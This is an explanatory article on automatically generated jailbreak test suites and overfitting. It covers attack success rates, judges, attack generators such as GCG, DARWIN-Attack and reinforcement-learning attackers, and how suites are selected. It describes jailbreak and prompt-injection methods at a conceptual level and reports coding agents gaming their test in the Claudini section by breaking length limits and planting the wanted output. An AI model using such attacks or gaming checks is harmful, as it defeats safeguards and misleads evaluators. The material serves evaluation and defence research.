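# Automatically generated adversarial test suites and overfitting to defences

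## Jailbreaks, defences and attack success rates

An automatically generated adversarial test suite is a collection of attack prompts, written by a program, that developers use to check whether an AI model's safeguards work. Developers want large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. People keep finding ways round the refusals, so testers attack the models first. Writing attacks by hand is slow, so testers increasingly use a generator, a program that produces attack prompts by trial and feedback. They usually report the result publicly as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR), whose meaning depends on what it counts.

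A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help it should refuse. For example, a library might tell its chatbot not to reveal the endings of detective novels. The chatbot declines when a reader asks outright who the murderer is, but it may give the name if the reader tries to find out by asking for the village newspaper's report on the morning after the arrest.

A prompt injection comes from a third party. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to summarise a page of book reviews in which one reviewer has hidden an instruction telling any AI system to recommend the reviewer's own novel. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt injection as an outsider working against the user, and a jailbreak as the user working against the model's designer. Jailbreaks mostly aim to produce harmful content, while injections target a particular person's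 data, files or email account.

A defence is anything meant to stop such attacks. Safety training changes the model itself. For example, the library's supplier could show the model thousands of requests for endings, some of them disguised, and reward it for declining. A cheaper defence is a protective prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before every conversation. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes one from an email assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The prompt forbids the assistant to reveal credentials, change its own files or run commands based on anything in an email. About 6,000 attempts against that assistant failed. Willison takes this as a sign that the labs' training against injections is working, but still would not rely on it where an attack could do irreversible damage.

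A guardrail is a separate classifier that labels a model's inputs or outputs safe or unsafe. At the library, a second program could check each reply before the reader sees it and block any that names a culprit. Developers often stack these defences, so an attack has to get past all of them. In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the model's response is still harmful. They also count false positives, which are ordinary requests that a guardrail blocks by mistake. A filter that blocked every mention of murder would keep the endings secret but make the chatbot useless for discussing detective novels.

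### From seed goal to verdict

A test starts from a seed goal, the plain harmful request that an attack prompt will disguise. For a test of eight models by the industry consortium MLCommons, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) narrowed about 12,000 plain prompts to 264 seed goals, 24 in each of eleven categories of harm (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). They considered a goal only if at least two of twelve trial systems had answered it unsafely, which is evidence that it can draw out something harmful. Among the goals that qualified, they preferred those that most systems had handled safely, since an attack needs a refusal to overcome.

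The target, the model under attack, then received each goal both in plain form and disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The published results include eleven of these techniques. The target answered every prompt in a new conversation with no follow-up.

The response then went to a judge, which can be a person or a model. Here it was an ensemble of language models that worked in stages. It checked for a refusal, decoded the response if it was encoded, and gave two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far the response treated the harm as acceptable and one for how much it would help someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either score made the response a violation. The final output was only yes or no. In the library chatbot example, the seed goal is "who is the murderer?", the attack prompt asks for a newspaper report, the response is the report, and the judge records a 1 if the report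 names the culprit.

Judges make mistakes. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 examples. A judge that searched for stock phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the best language model agreed 90.7% of the time. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time. Responses to disguised prompts can be even harder to judge. The judge that Maple and colleagues chose passed 16.4% of violating responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as violating. Those error rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of violating ones would report an ASR of at least 37.9%, and the overall ASR under attack was 18.65%. Presumably the human-labelled sample had a higher share of borderline cases than the whole benchmark, where many responses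 are flat refusals.

The ASR is the mean of the verdicts. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(M;B)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(g,p)\in B}J\big(g,M(p)\big)$$

where $B$ is the suite, a list of seed goals $g$ each paired with an attack prompt $p$; $M(p)$ is the response of model $M$ to that prompt; and $J$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. If 30 of 200 prompts succeed, the ASR is 15%.

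Measuring how much a jailbreak adds requires the attack success rate for both the disguised and undisguised goals. In the MLCommons test, the undisguised goals drew violating responses 11.08% of the time and the disguised goals 18.65%, so the disguises added 7.57 percentage points.

### One try or sixty

The formula above counts prompts. Many researchers count goals instead and allow several tries at each. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, for example, give every attack method up to 60 queries to the target per goal, and the goal counts as a success if any one of them works. With $K$ tries at each goal in a set $G$, the quantity becomes

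$$\mathrm{ASR}_K=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\ \max_{k\le K}\,J\big(g,M(p_{g,k})\big)$$

An attack success rate (ASR) can be much higher when it counts a prompt as broken if any of several tries succeeds than when it averages over tries. Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p=0.02$, whatever the goal, and the tries are independent. With one try per prompt, the ASR is 2%. The chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$, so 60 tries per prompt raise the ASR to about 70%, even though the model, attack and judge are the same.

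It would be convenient if one figure could be converted into the other, but the conversion depends on how the weakness is spread over the goals. Here are three imaginary models, each facing ten goals:

| Where the model gives way | One try per prompt | Best of 60 tries per goal |
|---|---|---|
| All ten goals, on 2% of tries | 2% | 70% |
| Five goals, on 4% of tries; the others never | 2% | 46% |
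| One goal, on 20% of tries; the others never | 2% | 10% |

All this assumes that the tries are independent. A generator that learns from its failures should do better than the table.

Some published comparisons of jailbreaks have given one attack more tries than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a paper that reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for its own attack and 0.31 for a rival. That paper had sampled 392 responses per goal for its own attack and counted the best one, but had used only one response per goal for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 undisguised requests from another study and gave each to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a setting that makes the output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The study that supplied the requests had reported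 31% for the same model with one try, and 88% for its best jailbreak. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but much of an attack's apparent advantage may come from repeated tries.

The same pattern appears in prompt injection. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives figures for a version that operates a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have passed 99% by the 25th. Attacks therefore probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed every time in others, as in the lower rows of the table.

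### Frozen, renewed and adaptive tests

A frozen suite is a set of attack prompts that every target receives unchanged. In 2024, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) ran 24 models through the same five collections of prompts, at a time when developers mostly chose which safety tests to report. Using the same prompts for every model makes the results easy to compare. But a frozen suite becomes less useful over time, because once the prompts are public, they can end up in the training of later models, whether or not anyone intends it.

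A renewed suite is a new frozen suite made by running the generation process again. Zhang and colleagues create and select the prompts on a handful of small development models, then give the finished suite to other models. Rerunning the process with a new development model, a new attack method or just fresh random choices produces the next edition. Every target gets the same prompts within an edition, but the prompts differ between editions, so comparing scores across editions takes some care.

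An adaptive attack is tuned to the defence under test. If the library's guardrail searches replies for the murderer's name, an adaptive attacker asks for the murderer's profession. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR, because nobody has yet tried to get round the defence. Nasr and colleagues go further and want defences to face attackers who know the design and can use a lot of computing power. That is the standard in computer security, and it is the right one for judging whether a determined person could get through. It is less useful for ranking models, since each model then faces different prompts and often a different amount of effort.

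Before 2022, people found failures in language models largely by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write half a million questions for a chatbot and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Of the questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply. A year later, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the search for suffixes, strings of text that weaken a model's refusal when appended to a request. Suffixes developed on small open models also affected commercial chatbots. New attack methods appeared faster than ways to compare them. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in the earlier literature and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences under a single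 set-up. JailbreakBench followed within weeks, with a public archive of attack prompts. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to build generators that learn from their earlier attacks. The one built by Qi and colleagues keeps a growing pool of strategies, which had reached 200 by the time of their main tests, while a guardrail trains on the attacks it produces.

### Overfitting in two directions

Suppose a programmer trains a spam filter on 800 emails and, as is standard, holds back another 200 to test it. The filter sorts 99% of the 800 correctly but only 85% of the 200. The gap is a sign of overfitting. The filter has learned accidental features of the 800, perhaps one busy spammer's signature, that don't recur in other people's mail. If the programmer then keeps adjusting the filter until it does well on the 200, they become training data too, and the filter's score on them is no longer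 a reliable estimate of how well it sorts new mail.

The test suite is one of two things that people fit to data in attack testing. Its makers keep the prompts that work on their development models, so those models serve as its training data. A suite is overfitted if its results depend on quirks of the models or defences it was built on. Early work by Perez and colleagues shows how this can begin. When they trained a question-writing model to provoke a single chatbot, it drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had found one weakness and kept exploiting it. The result doesn't show how another chatbot would respond to those questions.

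Maple and colleagues guard against this by barring any model that helped to create or tune the attacks from being a target. However, they mistakenly included a small Qwen model that had helped to generate one of the attacks and choose settings for others. They noticed after the runs, kept the model in, and warned that its result may look worse than it should.

A defence can also be overfitted to a test suite, so that its score on the suite overstates how well it does on fresh attacks of the same kind. The suite's prompts act as training data, and the fresh attacks as held-out test data. Developers can overfit without cheating, because choosing among five versions of a guardrail by their scores on a public suite is a mild form of training on it. Mazeika and colleagues use the usual remedy, splitting their harmful behaviours into 100 for validation and 410 for testing and forbidding anyone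 to tune on the test set. The MLCommons team keeps its attack prompts secret.

A new model may have a low ASR because the suite exploits weaknesses that only the development models had, because its developers trained it on similar prompts, or because it is robust. Three of the eight models in the MLCommons test gave fewer violating responses when the goals were disguised than when they were stated plainly. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons, including that the models failed to understand the disguises or that they recognised the style of a jailbreak, but say they can't tell from their data which is correct. One of the three was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The generator of Qi and colleagues reached an ASR of 99.7% against the same model, using HarmBench's goals, feedback from the target and up to 60 tries per goal. The two tests used different goals, judges and budgets, so the difference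 between their results doesn't measure overfitting, but the MLCommons result isn't evidence that the model is hard to jailbreak.

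## How automated attack generators work

Most attack generators run a loop, which Nasr and colleagues break into four steps: propose, score, select and update. Suppose a generator is trying to get a murderer's name out of the library's chatbot. It proposes eight disguised requests and sends them. A critic, which is another language model, scores the replies from 1 to 10. Seven are refusals and score 1, but one describes the arrest without naming anyone and scores 4. The generator selects the request that led to that reply, gives the request and reply to a language model, and asks for eight variations. The loop ends when a reply names the murderer or the budget runs out.

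An attack generator needs a score that shows which failed attempts came close. If the critic scoring them only marked each attempt as a success or failure, a batch of eight failures would all score the same, and the next eight attempts would be guesses. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues gave one of their generators the target's full replies as well as a critic's score from 1 to 10. They don't think the exact search algorithm matters much. Against most of the twelve defences they tested, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

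### Access, feedback and computation

Gradient search needs the most access, because it works from the target's weights. It starts from a reply that the attacker wants, such as "The murderer is", and adjusts the attack to make that reply more likely. Let $x$ be the attack text, $c$ the rest of the input, and $t_1,\dots,t_T$ the wanted reply, split into tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The search minimises the loss

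$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(t_i\mid c,x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the target gives to each token. The loss would be zero if the target were certain to give the wanted reply. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if the program swapped one token of the attack for another. The program tries the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. The suffix attack of Zou and colleagues, known as GCG, works this way. The estimates are rough, since text changes a whole token at a time and a small change of wording can have a large effect. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

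Genetic search and tree search need only the target's replies. A genetic search keeps a population of prompts and has a language model alter or combine the ones that score well. A tree search branches out from high-scoring prompts and drops the rest.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of a language model that writes attacks. Each attack receives a reward, and the model learns to write more attacks like the rewarded ones. A yes-or-no reward can be enough, because training compares many attempts at the same goal. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), the attacker wrote 16 attacks per goal and learned from a goal only if some succeeded and others failed. The share of goals that met this condition rose from 39% at the start to 89% by the end.

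A strategy library is an explicit list of methods for disguising a request. Building the list takes work, but the generator then needs no training and can work from a record of which methods succeeded or failed.

| Type of generator | Access to the target | Feedback | Example of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Weights | Gradient of the loss | GCG: 500 steps of 512 queries for one 20-token suffix |
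| Genetic or tree search | Replies | Graded score, often with the reply itself | Nasr and colleagues: eight new candidates per step, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Reinforcement learning | Replies, sometimes also token probabilities | Reward for every attempt | Tava: 36,864 attacks in one training run |
| Strategy library | Replies | Success or failure | Qi and colleagues: up to 60 queries per goal, once the library exists |

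### DARWIN-Attack

DARWIN-Attack, the attacking half of the system Qi and colleagues published in July 2026, is a growing library of strategies. Each strategy is a reusable template for disguising any request. The library started with 50 strategies and grew to 200.

To find new candidates, the system collects methods from technical documents, community discussions and safety reports, and turns each into a template. It also creates candidates by combining strong strategies from the pool or altering existing ones. When an attack fails, a language model uses the refusal to revise the strategy, and the revised version becomes a candidate too.

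Every candidate has to pass two checks. The system first compares the candidate's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with those of the strategies already in the pool, and discards the candidate if its cosine similarity to any of them is above 0.80. It then tries the candidate on a sandbox model, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using harmful requests that appear in none of the final tests. The candidate joins the pool only if its ASR there is at least 80%. This makes the sandbox a development model, and the threshold could exclude good strategies, because a disguise too complicated for a small model to follow would fail in the sandbox even if it worked on a larger model.

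To attack a target, the generator picks a strategy that has worked well before and applies it to the seed goal. If the target refuses, the generator applies a second strategy on top of the already disguised prompt, and then a third. After three failures, it starts again from the seed goal. It can try 20 chains, or 60 queries in total. With 200 strategies there are 8 million possible chains of three, so the generator needs a good way to choose among them.

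It chooses with a transition matrix, a table whose entry $T(i,j)$ is the probability of trying strategy $j$ after strategy $i$ has failed. All entries start at 1/200, or 0.5%. After each such step the generator updates the entry:

$$T(i,j)\leftarrow T(i,j)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_k T(j,k)-T(i,j)\Big]$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The update rate $\alpha$, set to 0.1, controls how much one result changes the entry. The term with $\gamma$, set to 0.5, gives credit to a step that leads to useful later steps, even if the step itself fails. The generator then rescales the row so that its probabilities add up to 1.

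One success raises the entry from 0.5% to about 9.5%, while one failure lowers it only to about 0.48%. Suppose strategy $k$ has just succeeded after strategy $j$, so $T(j,k)$ is about 9.5%. If the generator next tries $j$ after $i$ and fails, $T(i,j)$ still rises, from 0.5% to about 0.9%, because $j$ now has a promising follow-up.

The matrix has 40,000 entries and each goal can update at most 40 of them, so trying every pair once would take at least 1,000 goals. Presumably the generator mostly finds a few pairs that work and reuses them.

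It also keeps the matrix from one goal to the next, and resets it only for a new target or a new set of goals. Later goals therefore benefit from queries made for earlier ones, which the limit of 60 doesn't include. Qi and colleagues also let the rival attacks carry over what they had learned, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But someone who attacked a model for a single goal would probably do worse than the ASR suggests.

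The six rivals included a tree search, two systems that train an attacker, and an earlier system by some of the same researchers that chains strategies from a fixed pool. On HarmBench's goals, with the same budget for every attack, the results were:

| Target | DARWIN-Attack ASR | Best rival's ASR | DARWIN-Attack average queries | Best rival's average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.7% | 83.2% | 2.4 | 18.9 |
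| GPT-5.5 | 93.7% | 73.5% | 18.4 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.0% | 79.7% | 15.9 | 30.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.2% | 36.2% | 28.2 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 99.7% | 84.2% | 2.7 | 15.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (guardrail) | 99.2% | 82.7% | 3.7 | 25.3 |

The strategies weren't specific to the sandbox model, and the size of the pool doesn't explain the results. When Qi and colleagues drew at random from 200 strategies collected from outside sources, the ASR on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 25.2%, compared with 78.2% for the full system. They also removed one part of the system at a time. The ASR fell to 52.0% without outside sources, 56.5% without breeding, 59.0% without the revision of failed strategies and 65.0% without the matrix. Removing the matrix also raised the average number of queries on GPT-5.5 from 18.4 to 39.0.

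### Why generators repeat themselves

A generator rewarded only for successful attacks has no incentive to search for other kinds of attack once it has found one that works. The model that Perez and colleagues used to write questions is an early example.

Tava measured the effect in November 2026, in three training runs where the attacker's only reward was success. The target was a small model that also trained on the successful attacks. For each of 26 goals, Tava took eight attacks and calculated how far apart they were in meaning, as the average cosine distance between their embeddings. If $d_b(u)$ is that average for goal $b$ after $u$ updates of the attacker, the share of the original diversity that remains is

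$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

where ADR stands for attack diversity retention. After 24 updates it was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, a loss of 37% to 39%. Over the same period, the share of goals where the attacker's first attempt beat the original, untrained target rose from between 0% and 4% to between 58% and 85%. One of seven families of attack produced none of the 20 successes before training, and 63% of the successes in the last three rounds of attacks.

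Some of this decline comes from how diversity was measured. The attacks got longer, about doubling in length in two of the runs, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was between 28% and 32%, but this comparison was imperfect because most of the later attacks fell into the longest group. Tava also decided to stop training after seeing diversity fall below the threshold set in advance, which makes the result look more certain than it is. No run used an unchanging target, so the experiment can't show whether training against a changing one increased the loss. Given the reward, I expect some loss either way.

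The success rate alone would have hidden the attacker's loss of variety. By the end, at least one of every eight attacks succeeded on every goal, so a test suite built from the final attacker would look very strong but cover fewer kinds of weakness than one built from an earlier version.

Researchers have tried to reward variety since at least 2024. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added a bonus for novelty to the attacker's reward. Their attacker $\pi$ receives an instruction $z$ and writes a prompt $x$, the target replies with $y$, and training maximises the average of

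$$R(y)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x\mid z)+\sum_i\lambda_iB_i(x)$$

The reward $R(y)$ is higher for a more harmful reply. The term with $\beta$ penalises the attacker for drifting from an ordinary language model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which keeps its prompts readable. The term with $\lambda_E$ rewards randomness. The novelty bonuses $B_i$ compare $x$ with every earlier prompt, one by shared phrases and one by meaning, and shrink as the attacker repeats itself. Rewarding randomness alone helped little, because an attacker can choose at random among a few very different prompts and still miss most others. Attackers trained with the novelty bonuses found more varied prompts and were at least as successful as those trained without them.

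*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) builds variety into the search with a grid of ten harm categories by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. At every step, a language model takes a prompt from one cell and rewrites it to fit another. A judge compares the target model's replies to the new prompt and to the one already in that cell, and the prompt that drew the more harmful reply stays. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against two Llama models and 98% against two others. The grid prevents one successful kind of attack from replacing all the others, but it guarantees variety only along the two dimensions its designers chose.

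The diversity of an attacker's output also matters for overfitting. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports an experiment in which a reward for diversity slightly lowered an attacker's success within its training domain but raised it outside that domain. With other settings, the same reward made training collapse. *GPT-Red* (2026) lists diversity among the main goals for an automated attacker, along with generalising to new targets and staying within the limits of a realistic attack.

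### When the generator exploits its judge

A generator learns to write prompts that its judge rewards, and these don't always get harmful help from the target. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe EvoSafety, a system whose attacker they trained with a guardrail as judge. The reward was 1 for an unsafe reply, ½ for a controversial one and 0 for a safe one. It kept rising during training, but the prompts gradually drifted away from their seed goals. One goal was to obtain a social security number, but the attacker's prompt for it contained only rules about how to format a reply. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the judge, which gave high rewards even when the prompts didn't reliably produce harmful replies.

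Their remedy was to withhold the reward from any prompt that strays too far from its goal:

$$R_A=\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{sim}(a,g)>\tau\big]\cdot R_{\mathrm{judge}}$$

Here $a$ is the attack prompt, $g$ the seed goal, $\mathrm{sim}$ a measure of how similar they are in meaning, and $\tau$ the minimum similarity. The bracket is 1 if the prompt passes and 0 if it doesn't. Earlier systems compared the goal with the target's reply, so they had to query the target first. Checking the prompt avoids that query but is less direct, and Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt can resemble the goal when the reply doesn't. The check could also rule out some real attacks, because a well-disguised prompt may not resemble the request it hides.

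They then scored the finished attacker with a second judge, GPT-4.1. Its average ASR was 92.8% according to the guardrail and 86.3% according to GPT-4.1. On GPT-5.1 the gap was wider, at 21 points (80.5% against 59.5%). Most of this gap probably comes from a lenient guardrail rather than from the attacker exploiting it, since two rival attacks that were not produced by this training showed gaps of 19 and 19.5 points on GPT-5.1.

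A judge's mistakes can inflate a generator's success rate even if the generator never trains against that judge. DARWIN-Attack stops as soon as its judge, GPT-4o, accepts a reply as a full violation. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, 60 tries would produce a false success on 45% of goals. Qi and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the recorded replies again, and their attack's success rates on HarmBench's goals changed by at most one percentage point. Errors specific to GPT-4o therefore can't explain much of the result.

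The successful attacks may still be less harmful than they sound. Qi and colleagues also rated replies from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing their harmful help was. The average for Claude Sonnet 4.6, including failed attacks, was 0.47. Since 78.2% of the attacks succeeded, the successful replies can't have averaged more than about 0.60.

In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker could choose a phrase and had to make the target model output it. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which worked because language models tend to continue a repetition. Its high score did not measure how well the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues checked all their reported attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

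### AI agents that write attack algorithms

In the systems above, people designed the search and a program ran it. *Claudini* (2026) used a coding agent to design the search as well. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in most experiments, was given more than 30 published attack algorithms, their results, and a script that tested any new algorithm with a fixed amount of computation. It wrote an algorithm, tested it, read the results and tried again, about 100 times per run. All the algorithms needed access to the target model's weights.

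In one experiment, the agent developed algorithms to attack GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open guardrail from OpenAI. It developed them on a single harmful request, and the researchers held out 40 others, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best new algorithm reached an attack success rate of 80% on the held-out requests, compared with 48% for the best published one. A second, independent run reached 75%.

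The older algorithms overfit. The best of them reached a loss of 0.02 on the development request but 0.91 on the held-out ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.23 for the best new algorithm. The 80% figure is probably a little high, since the researchers reported whichever version in each run did best on the held-out requests. Still, the lead over the best published algorithm is 13 requests out of 40, and the published algorithms also had more than 30 chances to do well.

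Another experiment tested whether the algorithms also worked on other models and tasks. The agent had developed them on three small models, where the task was to make the model output ten random tokens. The researchers then used the algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. Each attack had to make the model print a particular word instead of following the user's instruction. On 50 instructions that the agent had never seen, the best new algorithm succeeded every time, compared with 82% of the time for the best published algorithm after automatic tuning.

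The search method carried over, and the researchers ran it afresh on the new target. A frozen suite needs a stronger kind of transfer, in which a finished prompt works on a model that the prompt's makers never tested. Still, the result suggests that an algorithm can be less tied to its development models than the prompts it produces are.

The agents sometimes exploited the test. Late in one run, Claude began to lengthen the attack beyond the permitted limit, try many random seeds, and start from earlier solutions. This sharply reduced the loss on the development request but did not help on the held-out ones. An agent running GPT-5.5 found it could put the wanted output into the starting text of the attack, which lowered the loss without improving the algorithm. The researchers excluded that version from the main comparison.

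Most of the progress came from combining published algorithms and tuning their settings. With only GCG and internet access, Claude's best loss on the random-token task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the library. Ordinary automatic tuning of the published algorithms had reached 1.41. EvoSafety's attacker also depended on its library of attack methods. Without it, the attack success rate fell by an average of 36.5 percentage points across three open models. Since developers can train a defence against the same published methods, a generator that relies on them may produce many new prompts that resemble attacks the defence was trained on.

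## Turning generated attacks into a renewable test suite

The attacks a generator finds aren't yet a test that other people can use. A generator uses more queries on some targets than on others and shapes its prompts around each target's refusals, so a developer who releases a new model next month can't give it the same test. They would have to run the whole search again, and small changes in an attack's settings can change its success rate a lot. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) traces bias and noise to several stages of a typical safety evaluation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its failures, also changes the mix of test prompts as new attacks turn up.

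Jailbreak Distillation, Zhang and colleagues' method, moves the search earlier, so every model gets the same 500 prompts. This also takes fewer queries per model than a separate search on each one, which could take 12,000 with 60 tries at each of 200 goals.

### The Jailbreak Distillation pipeline

The pipeline starts with 200 seed goals from HarmBench, in seven categories of harm. Eight published attack methods disguise them. Four of the methods write a single prompt:

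- TAP is a tree search.
- PAP rewrites the request using techniques of persuasion.
- AutoDAN-Turbo builds up a library of strategies.
- Adversarial Reasoning uses the target's loss as feedback.

The other four (ActorAttack, Red Queen, Context Compliance Attack and Speak Easy) write whole conversations. They go into a separate suite, in which the target only has to answer the last message.

Zhang and colleagues run each method on each goal against four development models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B) and pool all the resulting prompts as candidates. At one prompt per combination, the single-prompt methods would yield 3,200 candidates, and PAP produced several per goal.

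They then score each candidate by how many of the four development models it jailbreaks, including models it wasn't written for. A selection rule uses these scores to pick 500 prompts. They run the finished suite on ten evaluation models that weren't used to build it, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and larger versions of two of the development models.

### What makes a good suite

Zhang and colleagues judge a suite by four measures. Effectiveness is the average ASR over the $m$ evaluation models:

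$$\mathrm{Eff}(B)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{M}\mathrm{ASR}(M;B)$$

Separability is the share of pairs of models that the suite can tell apart. For each model they resample the prompts many times, which gives a 95% confidence interval $C_i$ for its ASR. Two models count as separated if their intervals don't overlap:

$$\mathrm{Sep}(B)=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } C_i\cap C_j=\emptyset}{m(m-1)/2}$$

Coverage is the share of the seed goals that appear in the suite at all. Versatility is the share of the seed goals on which the suite jailbreaks a model at least once, averaged over the models:

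$$\mathrm{Ver}(B)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{M}\frac{\text{number of goals on which some prompt jailbreaks } M}{|G|}$$

A suite can have high effectiveness and low versatility if it attacks the same few weak spots over and over.

Separability is a rather strict measure, because two models' confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between their scores is statistically significant. All the models answer the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would probably separate more pairs. High separability doesn't mean that the suite ranks the models correctly.

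### Three selection rules on six prompts

Suppose the library's supplier wants a suite of three prompts. There are two seed goals, to learn the blackmailer's name and to learn the murderer's name, and the pool holds six candidates:

| Prompt | Goal | Development models it jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Blackmailer | 1, 2 |
| B2 | Blackmailer | 1 |
| B3 | Blackmailer | 3, 4 |
| M1 | Murderer | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
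| M2 | Murderer | 1, 2, 3 |
| M3 | Murderer | 1, 2, 3 |

Ranking by success takes the prompts that jailbreak the most models, which are M1, M2 and M3. The suite then says nothing about blackmailers.

The best-per-goal rule cycles through the goals, each time picking the prompt that jailbreaks the most models not yet jailbroken on that goal. If it starts with the blackmailer, it picks B1, then M1, then B3, which works on the two models that B1 missed.

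Combined selection takes the best prompt for each goal, here B1 and M1, then fills the remaining places by success alone, so it adds M2.

| Rule | Prompts | ASR on the development models | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by success | M1, M2, M3 | 83% | 50% | 50% |
| Combined selection | B1, M1, M2 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Best per goal | B1, M1, B3 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Random choice, on average | Any three | 63% | 71% | 95% |

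### Results on the evaluation models

The real single-prompt suites followed much the same pattern on models they weren't built on:

| Suite | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by success | 81.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Combined selection | 80.3% | 75.6% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Best per goal | 73.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% | 100% |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 95% |
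| PAP alone | 69.9% | 77.8% | 76.2% | 98.5% |
| WildJailbreaks, an existing public set | 63.2% | 86.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Plain HarmBench goals | 18.4% | 75.6% | 18.4% | 100% |

Ranking attacks by success was 28.7 percentage points more effective than choosing them at random from the same pool. But it left out 45 of the 200 goals and was no more versatile than random choice. Combined selection restored those goals and was only 1.5 points less effective than ranking by success, so it looks like the better default.

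The most effective suite was also the worst for distinguishing between models. The difference between two models' scores comes only from prompts that jailbreak one and not the other, so a prompt that works on every model adds nothing to the comparison. On the suite ranked by success, Gemma 2 27B had an ASR of 90.2% and Llama 3.1 70B had 93.8%. With 500 prompts, the usual formula gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 87.6% to 92.8% and 91.7% to 95.9%, which overlap. A test that was harder for the attacker would leave more room for the models' scores to differ.

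This trade-off rests on a small difference and doesn't always hold. Ranking by success and best per goal differ in separability by only six of the 45 pairs that ten models make. Among the suites of conversations, combined selection had both the highest effectiveness (78.1%) and the highest separability (80.0%), while best per goal had the lowest separability (62.2%).

The average of 81.8% also includes one much lower result. A Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal state when it begins a harmful reply, had an ASR of only 7.0%, so the other nine models averaged about 90%. Zhang and colleagues report that the suite generalised to 13 held-out models, each with an ASR above 60%, but the circuit-breaker model wasn't among them. The suite clearly transfers to models with ordinary safety training. A low score on a model with an unusual defence is harder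 to interpret, because none of the development models had one.

### Tests made afresh for each model

*GuardVal* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) generates a new test for every model. Eight models take turns as attacker and defender in ten areas, such as misinformation and crime. The attacker turns a safety guideline into a question, builds a scenario around it and evaluates the defender's reply. An optimiser measures how much the attacker's text changes between rounds and pushes for a bigger change when the attempts become repetitive. The result is the number of rounds the attacker needs.

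Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that scores on different generated tests can't settle which model is more robust, since one test may simply be harder. Their remedy is to have every model face the same set of opponents, and to combine attack and defence in an Overall Safety Value:

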